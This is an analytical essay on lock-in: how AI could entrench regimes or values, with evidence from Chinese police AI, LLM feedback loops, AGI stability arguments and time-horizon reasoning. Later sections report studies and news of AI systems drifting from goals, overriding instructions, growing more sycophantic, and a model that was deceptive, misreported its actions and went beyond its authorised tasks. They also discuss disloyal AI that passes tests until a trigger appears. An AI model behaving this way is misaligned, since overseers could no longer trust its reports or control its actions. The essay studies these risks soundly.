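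A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. Nor did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run local governments that like new technology. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the main analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that if police AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten.

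The purchases may also sustain themselves, because unrest leads police to buy more, which pays for better technology, and better technology makes later unrest easier to suppress. Within two years of winning a contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, or 49 per cent more, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

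In Kuran's terms, the study measures only public behaviour. Fewer protests could mean that people had become more content, or that they were more afraid and hid their views more carefully. If fear was the reason, the regime would be better protected against small protests while the number of people ready to join a large one stayed the same or grew. Six years of data on local unrest therefore can't show whether facial recognition lowers the chance of a revolution.

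### Language models and their users' beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* concerns a form of entrenchment that nobody needs to enforce. In its mathematical model, an AI adviser and a group of users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes her own noisy measurements and listens to the adviser, which learns from all the users. The users treat the adviser as an independent source, so when it repeats what it has learned from them, they count their own opinions twice.

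Let *N* be the total number of participants, including the adviser, *λ*₁ the weight the adviser gives to each user's opinion and *λ*₂ the weight each user gives to the adviser's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. The group becomes confident of a false answer if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

and otherwise finds the true one. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But the threshold does not imply that any large enough group will go wrong, since people may trust an adviser less when it speaks for a bigger crowd.

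The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on political and social questions. An "authority", which the members believed was an expert, summarised the group's opinions and passed the summary back to them. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This is a weak test, because the members received no other evidence that could have corrected them.

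The data on real people come from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT through another website over about a year. If the feedback loop exists, the variety of ideas in users' messages should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, the main measure of variety took a significant downward turn at all three version changes in the data.

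Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of such ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. The researchers say they aren't yet certain why variety dropped when new versions arrived, and they call for randomised experiments. Falling variety is also not enough to establish lock-in, because it doesn't show that users had adopted false beliefs or that they would keep their beliefs in the face of good evidence.

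The study also did not test what would happen if people stopped using the chatbot. In the mathematical model, the false belief would vanish almost at once. Each user keeps a separate record of her own measurements, and without the adviser her opinion depends only on that record, which becomes more accurate over time. The model's lock-in therefore persists through any amount of new evidence but ends if the adviser is removed. Real users might recover more slowly, since few people remember which of their opinions came from a machine.

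### Which would last longer?

Enforcement could last much longer if machines replaced human enforcers. Romania's soldiers could stop fighting for the regime when they saw that it was losing. A machine that faithfully defended a constitution, if engineers could build one, would keep fighting. There are already small signs of this replacement in the Chinese data. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

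A regime that needs fewer enforcers can still be betrayed, because whoever controls the machines has more power. A regime with ten technicians in place of ten thousand policemen might face almost no risk of mutiny in the ranks but be easier to capture from within. MacAskill's design in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* avoids this by having military and police AI obey the constitution itself and stop anyone from building AI that doesn't.

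The case for entrenchment is that people have no reason to rebel against a regime they don't want to leave. MacAskill imagines an extreme example, a dictatorship that designs its subjects to approve of it and so doesn't need to watch them. He also describes how beliefs could become fixed without a dictator. A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith, and people might face strong social pressure to make themselves incapable of accepting views their community finds abhorrent. A society that designed its children to share its moral views could entrench those views without intending to.

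Approval designed into a regime's subjects may be less secure than it sounds. Designers can only plan for situations they have thought of. For example, subjects who adore their ruler might still split over which of two copies of him was the real one, and a regime that relied on approval instead of surveillance could be slow to notice. It would also need defences against outsiders, who were not designed to approve of it.

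A regime that combines enforced and entrenched lock-in could outlast one that relies on either alone. Suppose enforcement and popular support each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in any century. A regime that relied on only one would have a half-life of about 1,350 years. A regime with both might fall only if they failed in the same century, because loyal citizens would rebuild a broken police force and the police would have time to restore lost loyalty. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in one century is 0.25 per cent, and the half-life is about 27,700 years.

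These figures are illustrative, and the assumption that force and approval fail independently is generous. If there were also a 1 per cent chance each century of a disaster that destroyed both at once, such as conquest, the half-life would fall to about 5,500 years. Even so, the calculation suggests that rulers who want their regime to last have a reason to combine approval with some force rather than rely on either alone.

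### When one kind becomes the other

Enforcement can succeed so completely that it is no longer needed. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 people, by MacAskill's account. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe, and the Church no longer needed an army to keep it out. Governments can also make enforcement unnecessary without killing everyone who disagrees. Living Economics, a teaching site that explains Kuran's ideas, points out that private opinion eventually turns against views that people dare not express. For example, someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men may never think of it.

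Kuran suggests that new revolutionary governments turn to repression and indoctrination because their leaders remember how quickly support for the old regime collapsed. Repression protects them at first. If indoctrination works, the government may need to repress the next generation less.

The clearest evidence that an enforced arrangement had become entrenched would be a lapse in enforcement that everyone knew about and few people exploited. For example, police in some Chinese cities might let their facial-recognition contracts expire, and say so. If conditions that used to provoke unrest there then provoked none, people's wishes or habits had probably changed. The lapse would have to continue for years, because people who remember the punishments may suspect a trap. The behaviour of young adults who had grown up without enforcement would be especially informative. Researchers could also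 compare secret ballots with what people say openly. If the gap shrank because private opinion had moved towards the official line, that would be a sign of entrenchment.

Change in the opposite direction may be easier to notice. A government that has relied on loyalty might start to forbid emigration, pay informers or punish jokes that it used to ignore. One new law could be a response to a passing scare, but if the government had to keep raising penalties to maintain the same obedience, the arrangement would be coming to depend on force.

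## Whether advanced AI could bring the chance of change close to zero

An institution would need a hazard rate about 5,000 times lower than that of Ciliberti's empires to have an even chance of lasting a million years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make this feasible, because there is a technical remedy for each cause of past governments' collapse. Every remedy would have to work, because the total hazard rate is the sum of the rates from each cause.

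### Seven causes of change

| Cause of change | Proposed remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | AI systems that do not age, or much longer human lives | Minds that keep their values as they live on |
| Internal rebellion | AI soldiers, police and officials, and surveillance of everyone else | Loyal AI and a large lead in power |
| Foreign intervention | A world government or a similarly broad alliance | Agreement among the major powers, or the victory of one |
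| New technology | A lead too large for any invention to overturn and, eventually, nothing left to invent | Control over dangerous research until then |
| Natural disaster | Many sites, energy that doesn't depend on sunlight and, later, settlements in space | No disaster that reaches every site |
| Loss of information | Error-correcting codes and many copies | Errors that occur independently |
| Drift in values | Resets, supervision, testing and majority votes | Overseers that don't share the fault |

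It is unclear how much difference the end of ageing would make. Finnveden and his colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years without ageing. Both may be right, because most dictators fall before they grow old, so ageing has little effect on the average, but it still limits the rule of any dictator who survives every other threat.

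A rebellion can succeed if the army joins it or stands aside, or if the rebels defeat a loyal army. AI soldiers that shared the regime's goals would not mutiny, and a large enough advantage in weapons and surveillance would prevent a rebel victory. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect computing to become so cheap that a regime could assign an AI watcher to every person for a small fraction of its output. In 2022, eight advanced chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about $10 an hour.

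They think much less control would probably be enough. The regime would have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space it didn't govern, and it might have to suppress a few ideas. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

Foreign countries can destabilise a government without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face neither kind of pressure.

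New technologies have changed values by favouring some groups over others, as farming favoured hierarchical societies, and by changing how ideas spread, as the printing press helped Protestantism. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, expects such changes to end at technological maturity, when people have discovered essentially everything there is to discover. He adds that advanced AI would make forecasts much better, so rulers would be less likely to lose power through a mistake.

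MacAskill also describes how lock-in could happen without a world government. If territory became much easier to defend than to conquer, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. He thinks this might be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled them first could hold them for good. Earlier periods when defence had the advantage, such as the age of castles, ended when someone invented a better way to attack. His argument therefore holds only if defence keeps its advantage until there are no more weapons to invent.

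Karnofsky's list of the causes of change overlaps with this one but adds two. One is chaos, by which he means that rulers have never been able to see or control most of what happens in their societies. The other is the wish to improve things, which leads elected governments to keep changing their policies. He suggests that this wish might weaken in a very advanced society because there would be less left to improve. That is plausible for medicine or transport, but less so for moral disputes, where people may disagree about what counts as an improvement.

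Karnofsky considers military competition the cause of change most likely to survive. But he points out that competition could make the future predictable if it filled the galaxy with whichever beings worked hardest and fought most aggressively. In that case, no ruler would have chosen the outcome or be able to change it.

### Keeping a goal intact

The simplest form of digital error correction is repetition. Suppose a computer stores each digit of a file several times and regularly restores any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, three copies reduce the chance of losing a digit to about 0.03 per cent, and eleven reduce it to about one in 2 billion.

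More efficient codes exist. Finnveden and his colleagues cite the noisy-channel theorem, which implies that for long enough messages, a code can make the chance of error as small as one likes while increasing storage only by a constant factor. Calculations need protection too, because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. A computer can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

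These methods preserve whatever the founders stored, including their mistakes. They also can't prevent changes that arise while the computer is working correctly. An AI system that runs an institution has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are bound up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, something it learns may change them. The meaning of a concept may also shift. An AI told to preserve democracy could keep that instruction forever but come to interpret "democracy" differently.

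One remedy for drift is to reset the AI systems often to a thoroughly tested state. For difficult cases, the institution could start up an unused copy of the original AI and ask it to judge. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. But a copy from a thousand years ago would first have to learn what had happened since, which could itself cause drift. Comparing several copies briefed in different ways would help reveal this drift.

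Some work, such as scientific research, needs a mind that has studied a subject for years and cannot be reset every day. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that copies that have spent much less time on the subject should approve each of the researcher's insights or designs. These copies might not understand every step, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

They acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it meets something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, and only then acts against the institution. Tools for reading a system's internal computations might reveal the plan beforehand. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit large resources could develop AGI transparent enough for this.

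An institution that still feared drift could forbid philosophical enquiry, or halt technological progress so that its AI systems never faced an unfamiliar question. This would reduce the risk of drift but could leave the institution unable to escape when the Earth became uninhabitable.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and his colleagues describe as solid their claims that an institution could preserve information about its goals and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less certain that people could build AI with the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

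They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating. Over longer periods, they think contact with aliens is the most likely disruption. The models they cite suggest that we will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years.

Finnveden and his colleagues expect that a dominant institution would find it easier than today's developers do to build AI with the right goals. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The institution could ban rival systems, so its own AI would not have to match them on speed or cost. It might also accept an AI whose values were only close to its own if the alternative was to hand power to many future generations of people. But if developers lost control of AI before anyone had built the institution, the researchers expect that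 misaligned AI would rule the world. That would defeat the founders' plan, though it might lock in something else.

### Causes that affect every copy

Copies protect an institution only against losses that happen separately. Suppose an institution keeps everything it would need to rebuild itself at each of ten sites, and each site has an independent 10 per cent risk of destruction per century. The chance of losing all ten in a century is one in 10 billion. If the institution replaced any lost sites before the next century began, its half-life would be about 690 billion years. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each century of an event that destroys all ten sites together, the total risk rises to about 1 per cent and the half-life falls to 6,900 years. Building ninety more sites would not help, because the shared risk would still be 1 per cent.

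Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that large events can damage many components at once, so they propose spreading the copies across the Earth and eventually across space. Distance protects against earthquakes and asteroids but not against a design flaw, because copies of the same software have the same faults wherever they run.

Majority voting has the same limitation. If eleven copies of a judge each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. But suppose that a certain kind of argument exploits a flaw in their design and misleads each copy 60 per cent of the time. Adding copies then raises the chance that the majority is wrong, from 75 per cent with eleven copies to 98 per cent with 101.

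Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took 108 language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave and trained them to give consistent answers, for example by having each model choose among several of its own attempts and learn from its choice. This generally reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Africa and Mani suggest that agreement suppresses faults that come and go and reinforces stable ones. The results support their warning that "agreement is not the same as alignment", although the parallel with voting is loose, because much of the reduction in cheating came from training the models on their own answers without any selection among them.

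A flaw can also pass from one generation of AI to the next. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes how unsafe changes may survive later training or reach successor models through data that earlier models generate. An institution that used its current AI to build and test the next version could therefore have the same flaw in the AI that builds the new system, the AI that tests it, and the new system itself.

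Engineers could reduce these shared risks by giving the guards several different designs, but this would raise the risk of civil war within the institution. Finnveden and his colleagues warn that if different parts of an institution keep their own versions of its values, those versions may diverge and come into conflict.

A mistake in the argument for stability would affect every copy too. Suppose engineers calculate that an institution's hazard is one in a million per century, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they have overlooked something that makes it 1 per cent. The expected risk in the first century is about 0.05 per cent, 500 times what they calculated. The chance of lasting a million years is 94 per cent instead of the calculated 99. That is still much better than the chance under a known hazard of 1 per cent, because the engineers may have overlooked nothing. But more copies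 could never raise the chance above 95 per cent. To be more confident than that, people would need a better argument or a very long record of survival.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any deviation. Or competition in a stable universe might gradually select the values that help their holders survive and spread. His main criticism is of the takeover scenario.

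Hanson argues that immortality is not enough for a takeover, since we can easily imagine many immortals competing. He notes that, until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal. Immortality also does not guarantee stable values, as the history of cities and nations shows. Some writers expect an AGI to store its values in a separate module that learning would not change, but Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt this.

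*AGI and Lock-in* is consistent with most of that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also doubt that an AGI's goals would necessarily be separate from the rest of its mind, so they propose resets and supervision. An institution run by AGI could start up an unchanged earlier version of the system and ask it whether the institution has gone astray, which a city cannot do with its founders.

Hanson's remark that software rots is harder to answer. A stored program stays the same, but it works less well as the machines, other programs and users' needs around it change. A perfectly preserved AI could become useless in the same way, and the institution would then have to either let it learn, which risks drift, or stop the world from changing.

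Hanson also argues that MacAskill's 2022 book offers only one scenario that could produce a permanent takeover, and he is sceptical of it. In that scenario, a single AI improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else. MacAskill still expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into a decisive one. The feasibility argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeover, because Finnveden and his colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. Hanson's doubts are therefore a reason to think lock-in less likely, but not to think that such an institution would fail.

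In his last objection, Hanson grants that central power could produce stability, and on this point he is more worried about lock-in than MacAskill is. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values. Hanson warns that those institutions could end up fixing values permanently, and he expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under open competition.

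### History without rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, because the causes of that instability might be absent. This is reasonable, but all the important causes would have to be absent. Suppose foreign rivals accounted for nine-tenths of the hazard that Ciliberti's empires faced. An empire without rivals would then have a half-life of about 2,000 years, ten times longer than before. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a half-life of a million years, which is 500 times longer still. To reach that, an empire without rivals would also need AI that removes nearly all the internal hazards.

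The loss of rivals might also increase some internal hazards. A government that fears its neighbours has reason to keep its army competent and to copy reforms that work elsewhere. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that companies age through "Arrogance, Bureaucracy and Complacency". AI officials that never retired could preserve the founders' knowledge, but it is less clear what would keep an institution with nothing to fear from becoming complacent.

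Past states are a poor guide to how long a world government run by AI would last, but they are a better guide to how often rulers misjudge their own security. Anyone who claims that a new regime has dealt with every threat should allow for the same kind of error.

### Evidence from present AI systems

Installing values in an AI and keeping them there are separate problems. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave language models about 1,200 personas based on people who had answered the World Values Survey, and had them discuss topics such as water limits for farmers. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted later. The models were given these values in their instructions, so this is weak evidence about values that developers train into a system. But it suggests that a very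 stable institution could preserve values its founders never intended.

Training on harmless material can weaken a model's trained values. In an experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave several safety-trained models further training on chemistry lessons. Attempts to trick the models into breaking their safety rules succeeded about 2 per cent of the time before the lessons and 20 to 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry ones brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that such losses may be "a structural property of fine-tuning itself". The drift that Finnveden and his colleagues worry about therefore already happens, and a small share of safety examples can reverse it when researchers know what to measure. A long-lived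 institution would also need to correct changes that nobody had thought to test for.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Across 54 runs, the prompts continued to express honesty, clarity and curiosity as values, even after more than 100 revisions in the longest run. Stroganov measured only the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. The underlying model also stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment did not test whether values persist when one model replaces another. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that formal results on goal preservation apply to idealised agents. It leaves open whether safeguards would last through long sequences of updates to the systems that do the improving.

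Resets may be less reliable than they sound. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told AI agents to maximise a fund's profits while messages in the simulation urged them to reduce emissions instead. The newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of them read its record and continued its mistake. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A fresh copy of an institution's original judge would also have to read its predecessors' decisions, and might copy their errors. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may resist better.

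An agent's trained values can also override its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, told coding agents to favour speed over security and placed comments in the code arguing for security. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run. When its instructions favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it rarely departed from them. The tests were small and somewhat contrived. If the pattern is general, an institution could keep its AI loyal more easily by training it to hold the desired values than by writing them into a constitution. But anyone who knew those values could then use them to turn the AI against particular orders.

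There is also evidence on how reliably agents work. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton of data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Hamilton fitted a curve in which the chance of getting through a task of length *t* without failing is

exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

Here *λ* sets the timescale, and the hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is less than 1. He found that *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If *k* is 0.6, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete about 6 per cent of hundred-hour ones, compared with 0.1 per cent under a constant hazard.

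This isn't evidence that agents grow more dependable as they work, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that has got through the early part of a task is more likely to be on an easy one, and this selection could produce the same curve. The hazard falls too slowly for an agent to have any chance of continuing forever, since the cumulative hazard (*t*/*λ*)ᵏ grows without limit. Failing at a task is also different from abandoning a goal.

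Ord's warning about very high reliability is more relevant to lock-in. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but they differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below 99 per cent. For the agent in the example, that limit is about half a minute on Hamilton's curve and would be about ten minutes on METR's. An institution meant to last a million years would need its guards to be far more than 99 per cent reliable, and we can't tell from the present data how close any system is to that.

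A newer model may also behave worse than the one it replaces. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was also less likely to give up on hard tasks.

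The tests caught these faults before the release, which somewhat supports the idea that an institution could check each new system before trusting it. But we can't tell from this how many faults such tests miss. OpenAI and its competitors were also trying to build more capable products. A world government content with its existing AI could avoid the risk of new faults by never replacing it, provided the old system could still cope however the world changed.

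## Which time horizon a claim of lock-in should state

In a book chapter he quotes on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan puts a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and then lasting a thousand years or more. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports this in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* as a 5 per cent risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, and thinks the risk is much lower.

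They may disagree less than it seems. Suppose Caplan's 5 per cent combines a 10 per cent chance that such a government emerges with a 50 per cent chance that it then lasts a thousand years. If its hazard rate is constant, the chance that one emerges and lasts ten thousand years is only about one in 10,000, and for a million years it is practically nil. Someone could therefore accept Caplan's estimate and still think perpetual totalitarianism extremely unlikely. But 80,000 Hours also reports that Caplan thinks new technology could make totalitarianism far more stable, so the hazard rate might not stay constant.

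### The horizons people have claimed

The longest horizons in use are at least a billion times the shortest. The longest, billions of years, comes from Karnofsky. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he argues that people living as computer programs would need so few resources that their supply need not run out for billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, reserve the term "global value lock-in" for values that last at least millions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives no number of years but requires effects about as persistent as those of extinction.

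| Source | What would last | Horizon | Probability given | What sets the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation Research | A feature of the world, usually a harmful one | Centuries, millennia or longer | None | The wish to cover many kinds of threat |
| Caplan, on Econlib | A totalitarian world government | At least 1,000 years | 5%, including the chance that it emerges | Far longer than past totalitarian regimes lasted |
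| Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, on Earth | Institutions that pursue chosen values | Millions of years | No figure, but "especially confident" that it is feasible | How long life on Earth could survive |
| Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, in space | Institutions that pursue chosen values | Trillions of years | At least 20% that it is feasible | How long life in space could survive |
| Karnofsky | Who holds power, or which ideology dominates | Plausibly billions of years | None | How long digital people could avoid disruption |
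| Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* | A predictable effect on the value of the future | A meaningful fraction of civilisation's life | "Fairly likely" | Comparison with human extinction |

A horizon based on a physical limit, such as the future of life in space, is the longest that lock-in could last. It is not a forecast, though it is easy to mistake for one, because lock-in would last that long only if somebody wanted it to and succeeded in bringing it about.

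MacAskill's horizon is the only one that is relative to how long civilisation lasts. An effect that lasted ten thousand years would take up a large fraction of a civilisation's lifespan if it ended after fifty thousand years, but a negligible fraction if it lasted a billion. He adds the condition that civilisation lasts a long time, which excludes some of the odd cases, but we still can't tell whether an event meets his standard without some idea of when civilisation will end.

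### Why the distant future might matter most

If civilisation could last a million years, the next thousand are 0.1 per cent of its future, and an even smaller share if civilisation grows. People who use long horizons usually do so for this reason. The usual objection is that our influence will fade long before those horizons end.

Tarsney weighs these considerations against each other in two models. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, it settles the stars in every direction at a constant speed, so the resources it controls grow roughly with the cube of time. In both, a benefit secured today lasts only until the first "exogenous nullifying event", after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether anyone secured the benefit. For example, a later catastrophe could nullify an effort to save humanity. If such events occur at a constant rate *r*, the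 chance that none has happened by time *t* is exp(−*rt*).

In the model without growth, the expected benefit at each date is proportional to exp(−*rt*), and 99 per cent of the total falls within about 4.6/*r* years. With growth, the benefit is roughly proportional to *t*³exp(−*rt*), which rises until 3/*r* years and then declines. In this case, 99 per cent of the total falls within about 10/*r* years. If the hazard *r* is one in 1,000 a year, these periods are about 4,600 and 10,000 years. If it is one in 100,000, they are about 460,000 and a million years. Growth therefore only about doubles the horizon, while a hundredfold fall in the hazard lengthens it a hundredfold.

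Tarsney used the growth model to compare spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. Under deliberately cautious assumptions about the extinction spending, that option did more expected good only if *r* was below about one in 7,400 a year. At that rate, a benefit has a half-life of about 5,100 years. So even an argument based on the far future may not require anything to last for billions of years.

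Uncertainty about *r* favours longer horizons. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that *r* is one in 1,000 a year, but allow a 1 per cent chance that it is one in 100 million. In the model without growth, that 1 per cent chance accounts for 99.9 per cent of the benefit's expected duration. Tarsney recognises that such reasoning can be accused of fanaticism, which means letting small probabilities of enormous outcomes decide everything. Anyone who defends a billion-year horizon this way should say how much of the argument depends on the least likely rate.

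### Why a shorter horizon may be enough

Caplan writes on Econlib (2005) that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, long enough for him to start a world war and murder millions of people. A warning that a similar regime might last thirty years would be worth acting on even if nobody could predict anything about the year 3000.

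Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might produce societies that stay the same for billions of years. He says most of the spirit of his argument survives without this lock-in. If AI transformed science and left digital people or misaligned AI in charge of the world, but nothing about the world became fixed, he thinks this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. He regards lock-in as a less important weak point in his argument than the assumption that AI will change the world quickly and greatly.

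This is a persuasive reason to pay attention to AI now. But even without the billion-year claim, the argument requires the effects of the transition to last for some time. If the way the transition went made no difference a hundred years later, it would matter greatly to the people living through it and hardly at all to anyone else. Karnofsky therefore needs a horizon of perhaps a few centuries, which is much easier to defend than billions of years.

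Historical evidence can also guide forecasts only so far ahead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a 2 per cent chance each year of leaving the current "epistemic regime", the period in which past trends can still guide forecasts. Answers in a forecasting tournament on existential risk implied a much lower chance, between 0.05 and 0.7 per cent a year, but the 2 per cent figure also covers the possibility that the world merely changes too much for anyone to judge the effects of a policy. At 2 per cent a year, the chance that past trends still apply after a century is 13 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, near the middle of the tournament's range, it is 82 per cent after a century and about 50 per cent after 350 years.

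A forecast based on how long states have lasted should probably extend no further than a few centuries. Claims about millions of years need support that doesn't assume history will continue as before, such as the argument that error correction can preserve information for as long as the equipment runs.

Someone who makes a claim about a short time horizon can also live to see it proved wrong and learn from the mistake. A person who makes fifty predictions such as "this government will last another twenty years" acquires a track record, which nobody can do with thousand-year predictions.

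### Calendar time and the pace of events

Using a hazard rate per century means assuming that future centuries will contain about as much change as past ones. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to doubt this. Transistors can send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons, so AGI could think much faster than people. Wars and major shifts of power result largely from social processes and new technology, and faster thinking would speed up both. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* similarly expects civilisation to pass through many important technologies within years or decades.

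The empires in Ciliberti's data ended at a rate of about 0.34 per century. If events came ten times as fast and the risk of collapse rose in proportion, an empire's chance of lasting a century would fall from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and its half-life from about 200 years to about 20.

Not every hazard would speed up. Asteroids would arrive no more often because machines were thinking faster. If *a*(*t*) is the pace of events compared with the past, the cumulative hazard is the area under

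*λa*(*t*) + *μ*

where *λ* is the part of the historical hazard that depends on the pace of events and *μ* is the part that depends only on the calendar. Someone who wants to use a historical rate has to decide how much of it belongs to each.

The tenfold figure also assumes that institutions' responses speed up by the same factor as the arrival of threats. A human parliament with elections every four years would face forty years' worth of events between elections, so its risk might rise more than tenfold. A government run by AI might respond faster than threats developed, in which case its risk would rise less.

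The speed-up may also be temporary. Suppose the world will go through as much disruption as a thousand years would bring at the historical pace before there is little left to invent. An institution as fragile as Ciliberti's empires would have about a 3 per cent chance of surviving that disruption, whether it took a thousand years or twenty. If it took twenty and the world then became calm, those twenty years could be more dangerous than the next twenty thousand. A claim that an institution will last a million years is therefore much stronger if the period starts before the rapid change than after it.

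People could produce a very long lock-in while thinking only of their own lifetimes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human leaders who wanted only to keep power and stay safe for life might have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be. Suppose events come a hundred times as fast as normal and a ruler wants a 90 per cent chance of staying in office for fifty years. His government would have to withstand 5,000 years' worth of disruption, which would require it to be about 160 times as robust as Ciliberti's empires. If the pace then returned to normal and the government kept its defences, it would have a half-life of about 33,000 years.

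It can also matter whether we count calendar years or years as people experience them. Karnofsky notes that if digital people run much faster than humans, a lot of "time" could pass before the end of this century. If they thought a hundred times faster than we do, a dictatorship that lasted fifty calendar years would feel to them like 5,000 years. They could reasonably call it permanent, even though fifty calendar years is an ordinary length for a regime.

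### How climate science and carbon markets choose a horizon

The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". That time scale depends on the purpose. If a polluted lake needs 200 years to recover, the damage is irreversible for someone planning the next 30 years of fishing, but not for someone studying the next 2,000 years.

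This rule is sensible for lock-in too, provided it also counts deliberate reversal. The IPCC's definition counts only natural recovery, so the damage could be irreversible even if a nearby town could clean the lake in a year. Governments and moral codes change mostly because people set out to change them, so a definition that ignored deliberate effort would leave out the main way such arrangements end. The same glossary defines lock-in as a situation in which historic developments determine or constrain how a system develops. That definition has no time scale, so it covers both a coal plant and a million-year dictatorship.

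Researchers often leave the horizon out. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* analysed articles that made substantive use of these terms and found that 74.7 per cent did not explicitly define them. The review also stresses spatial scale, which is easy to forget in discussions of lock-in. A ruling party may be secure in one country for centuries while its ideology disappears everywhere else.

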